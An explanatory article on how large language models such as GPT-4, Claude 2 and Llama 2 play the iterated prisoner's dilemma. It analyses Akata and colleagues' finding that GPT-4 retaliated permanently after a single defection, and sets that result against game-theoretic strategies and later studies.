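# Cooperation and retaliation by large language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

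## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and how does a language model play it?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. They choose simultaneously in each round, then see each other's choice. A player always scores more in a given round by defecting, but two players who both defect each score less than if they had both cooperated. Economists, biologists and psychologists use the game to study how cooperation can survive among players who have a reason to cheat. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models play it. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Researchers want to know how often a model cooperates, how long it punishes a betrayal, and how both compare with human play.

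Early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name, to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each one freedom for giving the other away. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

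### A single round

Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects while the partner cooperates gets T, the temptation payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection, used T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The table lists the player's own points first.

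| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns a player 10 instead of 8. If the partner defects, defecting earns 5 instead of 0. Defection earns more either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 5 each, when they would have earned 8 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing their own move alone.

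The repeated game usually adds a condition, 2R > T + S, which Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) count as part of the standard game in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Without this condition, T could be so large that two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. Payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 meet the condition, since 16 is more than 10. Players who took turns would average 5 points a round, the same as if both always defected.

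### Known and open endings

If both players know which round is the last, two perfectly rational players will defect in every round, even though each can retaliate for earlier defections. The argument for this is called backward induction. In a ten-round game, no round follows the tenth, so the players treat it as a one-shot game and defect. In round nine, they already know that both will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they have no future cooperation to protect and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each player finishes with 50 points, when steady cooperation would have given them 80 each.

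The argument is valid, but it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to remain certain even after watching the other cooperate for several rounds, which a rational player would never do according to the argument. Without that certainty, the conclusion can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues showing that if a player thinks there is some chance that the partner returns cooperation for cooperation, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

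Leaving the end open removes the starting point of the induction altogether. In an indefinite game another round follows the present one with a fixed probability, the continuation probability, written δ. At δ = 0.8 a game lasts five rounds on average, but no round is ever certain to be the last. (A known upper limit on the number of rounds would be enough to bring the argument back.)

How large must δ be for cooperation to hold? The usual yardstick is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

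R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once, and from then on both sides defect:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the payoffs above, this threshold is (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4. At exactly 0.4, cooperation and defection are each worth 13.3 points. At 0.8, cooperation is worth 40 points and defection 30, while at 0.2, defection is worth more, 11.25 points to 10. S does not appear in the formula because a player deciding whether to defect against a cooperator never risks receiving it.

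Cooperation becomes possible at the threshold, but not necessarily likely, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, which give a threshold of 0.35, and a continuation probability of 0.8. Anwar and Georgalos point out that even this far above the threshold, what the players do depends on what each expects of the other.

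### Six strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game. The best-known strategies became famous through computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which programs sent in by game theorists played one another hundreds of times. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, won the first tournament. It also won the second, even though all 63 entrants had seen the results of the first. In a close re-creation in 2005, it came only fourteenth of fifty, so its success depended partly on which strategies it played against.

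Always cooperate and always defect make the same move every round, whatever the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that answers some fraction of defections with cooperation, and it is meant for games in which players sometimes defect by accident. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

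The fraction of defections that generous tit for tat forgives varies between sources. A formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets it at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0, these are 0.75 and 0.6, so the player would cooperate after 60 per cent of defections. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the same name for a program that cooperates after 10 per cent of them.

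All six strategies need to remember only one round, and this allows a compact notation. The previous round had one of four outcomes: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move written first. Four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, then describe the strategy completely except for its opening move. The table lists them, with g for the generous fraction. It also shows what each strategy does when a partner defects once, after a run of mutual cooperation, and then cooperates for good. (Always defect, of course, never has such a run behind it.)

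| Strategy | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Round right after the defection | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Defects | Defects |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1, g, 1, g | Cooperates with probability g | Cooperates |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Defects | Defects |
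| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Defects | Defects |

The last row may be surprising, because win-stay lose-shift is known for repairing cooperation. It does so when the partner retaliates, since both players then defect and earn only P, and the strategy switches to cooperation. But if the partner goes back to cooperating, the strategy earns the temptation payoff, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. Against such a partner it makes the same moves as grim trigger, so a player who defects to the end of the game could be following either rule or neither. Han and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. Several textbook rules often prescribe the same moves over ten rounds, so they report only which rule a game most resembles.

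Researchers estimate the four probabilities for a real player, human or machine, by counting moves. If a model cooperated in 90 of the 100 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, its first probability is estimated at 0.9. Some of the counts can be very small or zero, since a player who never defects never produces a DC or a DD.

Many studies shorten the list to two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the chance after the partner defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls the difference between them the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always cooperate and always defect, which ignore the partner's last move. The two numbers leave out the player's own last move, so they can't fully describe grim trigger, which always cooperates after CC and never after DC, even though the partner cooperated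 in both.

Han and colleagues keep all four numbers and use them to separate three tendencies. Reciprocity is again the effect of the partner's last move, persistence is the tendency to repeat one's own last move, and matching is the tendency to cooperate after both players made the same move. Tit-for-tat is pure reciprocity, and win-stay lose-shift is pure matching. Han and colleagues also warn against measuring reciprocity by subtracting the DC number from the CD number, because tit-for-tat would then score 0 − 1 = −1 despite being purely reciprocal.

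### Two meanings of forgiveness

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, defines forgiveness as the probability of cooperating in the round after the opponent defected. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses essentially the same measure, which is now common in work on language models. By this measure, tit-for-tat never forgives, because it always defects in the round after the opponent defects. Axelrod, who counted forgiveness among the reasons for tit-for-tat's success, meant a willingness to cooperate with a partner who defected earlier but has since stopped.

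Immediate forgiveness is best distinguished from return to cooperation. Immediate forgiveness means cooperating in the round right after the partner defects, while return to cooperation means cooperating again once the partner has gone back to cooperating. Suppose a partner plays C, C, D, C, C, C. Tit-for-tat plays C, C, C, D, C, C against it. Tit-for-tat scores zero on immediate forgiveness because it defects in round four, its only chance to forgive immediately. It gets a full score on return to cooperation because it cooperates in rounds five and six, its two chances to do so. Grim trigger plays C, C, C, D, D, D against the same partner and scores zero on both measures.

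A measure of immediate forgiveness alone thus gives the same score to a player who punishes for one round and a player who punishes forever. In the four-number notation, immediate forgiveness after a betrayal is the CD number, which is 0 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Return to cooperation after a round of punishment is the DC number, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for grim trigger. The economists Anwar and Georgalos call the CD response "leniency" and reserve "forgiveness" for the DC response, so a player can be forgiving in their sense but not in Affonso's.

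### From game to prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text, so experimenters have to put the game into writing. Akata and colleagues used a prompt with three parts. The first part contains the rules, with one plain sentence giving the points each side wins for each of the four outcomes, and a statement that the game will last ten rounds with the same player. The second part is the history so far, and the third is the question of which option the model chooses. The options have the neutral labels J and F because words like "cooperate" and "defect" might push the model towards one answer.

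The model replies with a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the model gave its most probable answer. When both players have answered, a program works out the points, adds the moves and scores to the history, and sends the whole text again for the next round. If the partner is another model, it gets the same account from its own side. If the partner is a fixed strategy, ordinary code supplies the moves. The model itself does not change during the game, and all its information about its partner is in the prompt.

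Later experimenters kept this outline but changed the details. Affonso picks the labels at random from six pairs of letters, shuffles the order of the options, and sets the temperature to 1. His models can also write before they choose, using up to 4,096 tokens for ordinary models and 16,384 for those that reason at length first. Han and colleagues present the game as a criminal interrogation, with "Option A" as defection, and score it in penalties, so lower numbers are better. Their program searches the model's free-text reply for a choice and prompts it up to twice more if it finds none. After a third failure, the program records a defection, which could slightly lower the measured cooperation rate but not raise it.

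To make the game indefinite, Payne and Alloui-Cros add a sentence to the prompt giving the probability that the match ends after each round. They also tell the model to maximise its total score and ask for its reasons, followed by the letter C or D. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the probability of continuing is at least 0.5. They ran matches with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. The continuation probabilities are therefore 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the first two settings but not the third.

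## What did GPT-4 do after a single defection?

When its partner defected in the first round of a ten-round game and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Akata and colleagues first posted their study in May 2023, with three OpenAI models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025 covers five: GPT-4, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five date from 2022 or 2023, so they were already old when the journal published the result.

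### The games

Akata and colleagues had the models play 1,224 ten-round games of six kinds, including the prisoner's dilemma, against one another and against copies of themselves. They scored each model by the points it won as a share of the most it could have won if both players had acted in its favour. In the prisoner's dilemma family, GPT-4 came first with 0.87, and the rest ranged from 0.73 for Llama 2 to 0.84 for text-davinci-003. This surprised the researchers, since people find these games difficult. But the score doesn't show whether a model earned its points by cooperating with a cooperative partner or by exploiting one.

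So they examined one prisoner's dilemma closely, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. They added three players with fixed strategies to the five models. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one, "defect once", defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine, whatever its partner does. They included this last player to see whether a model would start cooperating again with a partner that had gone back to cooperating. Each of the eight players played against all eight, including a copy of itself.

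GPT-4 cooperated in the first round against the defect-once player and scored nothing. It then defected in all nine remaining rounds while its partner cooperated, earning 10 points each time. GPT-4 finished with 90 points and its partner with the 10 from its opening defection, for a combined 100. A tit-for-tat player in GPT-4's place would have defected only in round two, and both players would have finished with 74, for a combined 148. In the terms introduced earlier, GPT-4 showed neither immediate forgiveness in round two nor any later return to cooperation.

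"Never cooperated again" describes only nine consecutive choices in a single game, and repeating that game at temperature zero should add almost no new evidence. The partner also defected before the two had cooperated. GPT-4 might have responded differently to a defection in round six, after five rounds of mutual cooperation, but games against the defect-once player can't test that.

### The scores against each opponent

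This table uses the published score matrix to list each model's points against the three fixed opponents when the model was the first player. The number in brackets is how many rounds the model defected in.

| Model | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 (0) | 45 (9) | 90 (9) |
| Claude 2 | 98 (9) | 40 (8) | 88 (8) |
| text-davinci-003 | 98 (9) | 20 (4) | 74 (1) |
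| text-davinci-002 | 80 (0) | 0 (0) | 72 (0) |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 (0) | 0 (0) | 72 (0) |

GPT-4 scored 80 against the unconditional cooperator by cooperating in all ten rounds, for 8 points each. It could have scored 98 by cooperating once and then defecting, as Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 did, or 100 by always defecting. It cooperated even in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in these games, but "unforgiving" fits the results much better than "selfish". A selfish player would have exploited the partner that never defected, but GPT-4 exploited only the one that had defected first.

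Claude 2 comes closer to plain selfishness. It defected in eight or nine rounds out of ten against every opponent. It defected slightly more often against the player that always cooperated than against the one that defected once, so its defections against the latter can hardly count as punishment.

Against the player that defected once, text-davinci-003 also defected once and scored 74, exactly the tit-for-tat result, so it did return to cooperation. Yet it defected nine times against the partner that never defected. No sensible rule of reciprocity would treat a partner that defected better than one that always cooperated, so the model may not have been following any rule that makes sense across games.

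Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 look like saints, with no defection against anyone. I would be a mistake to read much kindness into that.

In the Battle of the Sexes, another game in the study, both models also chose one option in every round against every partner. Akata and colleagues had already dropped several smaller open models, including Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, because more than 95 per cent of the time they picked whichever option came first in the prompt. A model that gives the same answer every round, for whatever reason, will look like a perfect cooperator if that answer is to cooperate.

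GPT-4's games against the other models add two more cases of betrayal. It cooperated for all ten rounds with Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and its own copy. Against text-davinci-003 it defected eight times and scored 83. Only one combination of outcomes fits both numbers: GPT-4 defected on a cooperator in seven rounds, text-davinci-003 defected on a cooperating GPT-4 in one, both cooperated in one, and both defected in one. This resembles the defect-once result, in that GPT-4 defected against a partner that mostly cooperated.

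The game against Claude 2 went differently. GPT-4 defected seven times and scored 43, which again allows only one breakdown: one round of mutual cooperation (8 points), seven of mutual defection (35) and two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected (0). By the second of those two rounds, Claude 2 had already defected, so a grim trigger player would not have cooperated. GPT-4 therefore sometimes cooperated after a defection, though not with the partner that had gone back to cooperating.

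Akata and colleagues also write that GPT-4 played generally better than all the other agents, but the row totals support a more modest claim. As first player, GPT-4 collected 581 points over its eight games, well above the average of 490 for the other seven players, but Claude 2 collected 631 and the always-defect strategy 640. Defection scored well in this field because three of the eight players never defected, whatever their partner did, and a fourth defected only once.

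### Changes to the prompt

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt could have produced the result. They changed the order of the options, replaced the letters J and F with other pairs, and expressed the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points. They also tried two cover stories, stated an explicit goal, lengthened the game, and described the outcomes in words instead of numbers. They concluded that no particular feature of the prompt explained GPT-4's unforgiving play.

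The article's chart of labels and units plots how often GPT-4 and the defect-once player both cooperated. This rate can reach at most 0.9, because the partner always defects in round one. It was 0.1 or less in most combinations, meaning that both sides cooperated in at most one round, but it was higher in two combinations that used coins. Calling the payoffs coins doesn't change the incentives, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Joint cooperation was low across most of the wordings, which is decent evidence that the result wasn't an accident of one prompt, but a change that should have been irrelevant sometimes weakened the pattern.

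Two other changes gave GPT-4 information about its partner, and they had opposite effects. The first was meant to test whether GPT-4 had failed to detect that its partner was cooperating again, or had detected it and defected anyway. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first, which earns 95 points instead of 90.

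This rules out the idea that GPT-4 would have cooperated if it had been told that the partner was harmless. It doesn't establish that GPT-4 inferred this in the original game, where the prompt contained only the past moves. By contrast, GPT-4 never defected against the unconditional cooperator, although it would have gained by doing so. One possible reason is that nothing in the prompt guaranteed that the partner would keep cooperating.

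Helmholtz Munich's *AI Meets Game Theory*, a press release about the study, quotes one of its authors, Eric Schulz, as saying that the AI sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good". That is a fair description of the game in which GPT-4 knew the partner's plan. It is a poor description of the game in which GPT-4 passed up 20 points against a partner that always cooperated. (Whether permanent defection was good play is a separate question, and the known last round matters a great deal to it.)

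For the second change, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner sometimes makes mistakes. They took the idea from experiments with people, who forgive more readily after hearing this about other players. In the 2023 version of the study, they report that GPT-4 then resumed cooperating in round three. It punished the defection for one round, as tit-for-tat does. If it kept cooperating to the end, it earned 74 points, 16 fewer than by continuing to defect, while its partner earned 74 instead of 10.

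The partner was the same program in both versions and never actually made a mistake. The versions differed in a statement that gave GPT-4 another way to explain the defection. Since one such statement could end the permanent retaliation, it is hard to call that retaliation a fixed trait of the model. GPT-4 also gave up points to cooperate again, which counts against a simple drive to maximise its score.

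### The last round and the chance of another

People cooperate more when they are likely to meet again. Akata and colleagues found no such adjustment in GPT-4, which did not change its play in the last round or respond to differences in how likely the game was to continue. However, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), describing these supplementary tests in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, report that GPT-4 defected in every round when told that the game might end after each round, even when the chance of ending was very small.

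GPT-4's behavior was nearly the reverse of what theory would suggest. It began by cooperating in a game of exactly ten rounds and continued for as long as its partner did, although backward induction predicts defection in every round. Yet it never cooperated in a game that was almost certain to continue after each round, even though the probability of continuing was far above the 0.4 at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

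Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to do backward induction and long-term planning because it learned by predicting the next token, and that it falls back on defection when the situation is uncertain. Its failure to defect in round ten fits the suggested inability to plan. The rest is speculation, since none of the experiments varied how a model was trained. The explanation also does not easily explain why GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also learned from next-token prediction, kept cooperating when Pal and colleagues stated a stopping probability in their prompt.

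### Predicting the partner's move first

The last change Akata and colleagues made came from the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If they match, the player whose favourite was chosen gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they don't match, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When its partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time.

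When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the alternating partner's next move, it did so correctly from round five onwards. When it observed a game between two other players, it predicted the pattern correctly by round three. GPT-4 could therefore predict the pattern without acting on the prediction. Akata and colleagues then asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They call this social chain-of-thought prompting, after the broader technique of having a model write out its reasoning before answering. With this prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate from round five.

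To see whether the technique would also help with people, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants through the online research platform Prolific. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in random order, for a fixed payment and a bonus that grew with their points. The instructions said that the opponent could be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version in both games, and the other faced the version that predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own. After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a human.

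In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation was slightly more common with the version that predicted first (β = 0.24, P = 0.01). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.42, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants' scores did not differ detectably between the groups (β = 0.10, P = 0.64). The Bayes factor for scores was 0.2, which means the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference. In the Battle of the Sexes, both coordination and scores rose.

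More joint cooperation does not necessarily earn the human player more points. The participant gets 3 more points when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection, but 2 fewer when it replaces a round in which the participant would have exploited GPT-4. Helmholtz Munich's press release says the technique made the AI more effective at reaching mutually beneficial outcomes, even with human players. The scores support this claim for the Battle of the Sexes but not for the prisoner's dilemma.

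Participants were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human (β = 0.54, P < 0.001), though this estimate pools guesses from both games. The article's confidence interval for it, 0.05 to 0.42, does not contain 0.54 and is identical to the interval for joint cooperation. This looks like a copying error, so the estimate's precision is unclear.

These results don't show whether predicting first made GPT-4 more forgiving. Joint cooperation can also rise because a player defects less often to begin with or because its partner behaves differently. Games against the defect-once player would distinguish these explanations, but the matrix of prisoner's dilemma games has no row for GPT-4 with social chain-of-thought.

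In theory, too, the technique should help little in this game. Defection dominates in a single round, so correctly predicting the next move gives a player no reason to cooperate. The only reason to cooperate is the effect on later rounds. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, under certain assumptions, agents who predict only the next move and choose their best response to it will settle close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, agents have to compare whole plans for the rounds ahead. Simulations in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, agreed with the theory.

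GPT-4's small increase in cooperation with people doesn't refute Kang's proof, because the proof concerns agents that respond well to their predictions, and GPT-4 may not have done so. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* later found a similarly weak connection between prediction and play in the inspection game, in which each player tries to outguess the other.

The 2026 study found that social chain-of-thought raised the average payoff of newer models, but only GPT-4.1 predicted its opponent better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse.

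## Was GPT-4's permanent retaliation a mistake?

GPT-4's permanent retaliation was not a mistake if the aim was to score points against that particular partner. GPT-4 earned 90 points, 16 more than tit-for-tat would have. Permanent retaliation loses many points when the partner can retaliate too, or when players sometimes defect by accident, but neither was true in this game.

### Scores against a partner that never hits back

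The defect-once player defects in round one, then cooperates whatever its partner does. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, a ten-round game against it ends as follows.

| Player's strategy | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Grim trigger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Always cooperate | 72 | 82 | 154 |

From round two onwards, a player who defects earns 2 points more than by cooperating, and the partner loses 8.

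The strategies with the highest individual scores therefore produce the lowest joint scores. The two players earn a combined 16 points in a round when both cooperate and 10 otherwise, so their joint score depends only on how often both cooperate.

Always defect scores highest, but it isn't retaliating, since it defects in round one before seeing any of its partner's moves. From round two onwards, a player who bears a grudge and a player who exploits everyone make the same moves against this partner, so those moves don't show which kind of player GPT-4 is. GPT-4's cooperation with the unconditional cooperator is weak evidence that it isn't a plain exploiter, which would have defected there too.

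GPT-4 may have kept defecting as a punishment, but it may also have done so because an earlier defection had gone unpunished. It defected in round two, and its partner still cooperated in round three. GPT-4 could see this in its prompt from round four on. It never had such evidence about the unconditional cooperator, because it never defected against that partner.

The ranking changes when the partner retaliates. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included such a partner, suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in round one and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, always cooperate earns 72 points, while always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat each earn 50. Grim trigger defects against a cooperating partner once, in round two, but both players then defect to the end. Tit-for-tat and its partner copy each other's last move, so they take turns defecting, and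 tit-for-tat alternates between 0 and 10 points.

If their opponent cooperates in round one, suspicious tit-for-tat and the defect-once player make identical moves in the first two rounds. When GPT-4 retaliated in round two, it therefore had no basis for predicting whether this would lower its score in later rounds.

### Did GPT-4 play the equilibrium?

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's continual defection "the equilibrium policy in this finitely played game", but say it lowered the joint payoff. Their description is right for nine of GPT-4's ten moves, but an equilibrium is a pair of complete strategies, and GPT-4's complete strategy isn't part of one.

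For repeated games, theorists often use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' strategies are best replies to each other, but one of them can still contain a foolish plan for a situation that never comes up. For example, a player might plan to defect in every round unless the partner cooperates in round five. The exception makes no difference against a partner who always defects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring best replies from every point the game could reach. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, whatever has happened before.

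GPT-4 played as this strategy prescribes after its partner defected in round one. But the strategy also prescribes defecting in round one, when GPT-4 cooperated, and defecting against the unconditional cooperator, with whom GPT-4 cooperated all ten times.

Grim trigger fits better. It would have defected in none of the ten rounds against the unconditional cooperator and in nine against each of the other two fixed opponents, and so did GPT-4. These games also count against win-stay lose-shift, which makes the same moves as grim trigger against the defect-once player. Against the unconditional defector it would have switched back and forth and defected only five times. (GPT-4's game with Claude 2 still fits neither rule.)

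But grim trigger is not an equilibrium strategy in a ten-round game either. Two players who both use it earn 80 points each, but one who knew the other's strategy could earn 82 by defecting in round ten, when no punishment can follow. It can be an equilibrium only if the game has no known last round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Nash described the strategy now called grim trigger in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment, and noted that it is an equilibrium in the indefinitely repeated game.

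Equilibrium play also doesn't always score well, even when everyone knows which round is last. Most of the entrants Axelrod (1980) recruited for his first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, were experts in game theory. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that they knew how long the matches would be, unlike the entrants to his second tournament. Backward induction therefore applied in full, yet tit-for-tat won, and the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Cooperation scored well because enough of the programs reciprocated it.

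So a known last round doesn't by itself justify unforgiving play. A simpler defence of GPT-4's retaliation is that this partner didn't punish defection. The best reply to such a partner is to defect, regardless of what two perfectly rational players would do.

### The cost of retaliation when players make errors

Suppose that each move has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, so that a player who means to cooperate defects instead, or vice versa. Both moves come out as intended in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of rounds, so at least one goes wrong in the other 9.75 per cent. Two grim trigger players will meet their first error after 1/0.0975 ≈ 10.3 rounds on average. Soon after that, both will be defecting permanently, even though neither intended to defect first.

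Tit-for-tat has a milder form of the same problem. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (R + P + S + T)/4 points a round. With the payoffs used here that is 5.75, the same as two players choosing at random would earn, compared with 8 for steady cooperation. The long-run average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half, though a lower rate delays the decline.

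Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage without inviting exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits him with the formula for generous tit-for-tat, a name it takes from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In that formula, the share of defections to forgive, g, is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

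Each of the two terms limits g to prevent one way of exploiting a forgiving player. The first applies to a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The partner gains T − R by defecting, but loses R − S in the next round if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. The partner therefore has no expected net gain as long as T − R is no more than (1 − g)(R − S). This sets the first upper limit on g, which is 0.75 in GPT-4's game.

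If a partner always defects, the generous player forgives a share g of those defections, so the partner averages gT + (1 − g)P points a round, while a cooperator earns R. The second term is the largest g that keeps the defector's average at or below R, here 3/5 = 0.6. At that level, a constant defector earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points a round, the same as a cooperator.

The limit is the smaller of the two numbers, which is 60 per cent in this game. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but its own formula yields 1/3. The formula applies when errors are rare.

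The length of the game affects how much the choice of strategy matters. The table gives the expected points per player when both players use the same strategy and 5 per cent of moves go wrong, again with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0.

| Both players' strategy | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 77 | 771 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 60 per cent | 76 | 755 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10 per cent | 71 | 668 |
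| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 592 |
| Grim trigger | 68 | 529 |

Over ten rounds, grim trigger scores only about a point less than tit-for-tat. Over a hundred rounds, it scores 63 points less than tit-for-tat and 226 less than the more generous version. Forgiving even one defection in ten, as the program in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments does, recovers a good part of the loss. The always-cooperate strategy scores highest only because its partner here is equally harmless.

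A mixed field of strategies is a harder test of generosity, but generous strategies have often done well there too. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a tournament with noise in which tit-for-tat did poorly and generous strategies did well. Generous tit-for-tat won a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, also with noise, according to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011). The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another tournament, in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat came sixth of 21, behind programs including tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row.

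Unforgiving strategies can nonetheless persist despite errors once they are common. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a noisy version of the game in which players take turns, and let the more successful strategies spread through a population. The population could settle into always defecting, grim trigger, or a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy they call Forgiver. In a population of grim trigger players, no single player gains by becoming more forgiving, even though everyone would be better off in the cooperative mixture.

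Knight and colleagues provide evidence against the case for generosity. They recovered the original code of the 63 strategies in Axelrod's second tournament and reran them with 1 per cent of moves flipped. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than the average, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70 per cent of the time and finished outside the top ten. A variant of tit-for-tat with a built-in way to escape alternating defections came tenth. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had included them. Still, the results show that a strategy more forgiving than its rivals won't necessarily win, since some of them can exploit it.

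There is no reason to be generous when error rates are very high. As the rate approaches one half, moves become random and carry no information about the partner. The best reply to a random player is to defect every time.

### Sound self-interest or a poor disposition?

GPT-4's game was short and free of errors, and its partner never retaliated. From round two onwards, no other sequence of moves would have earned GPT-4 more. Akata and colleagues concede that defection can be optimal when the number of rounds is known and the partner is sure to cooperate. GPT-4's play also fits Knight and colleagues' advice to be ready to retaliate in short matches and generous in noisy ones. On points alone, GPT-4's mistakes were cooperating in round one, which lost it 5 points, and not defecting against the unconditional cooperator, which lost it 20.

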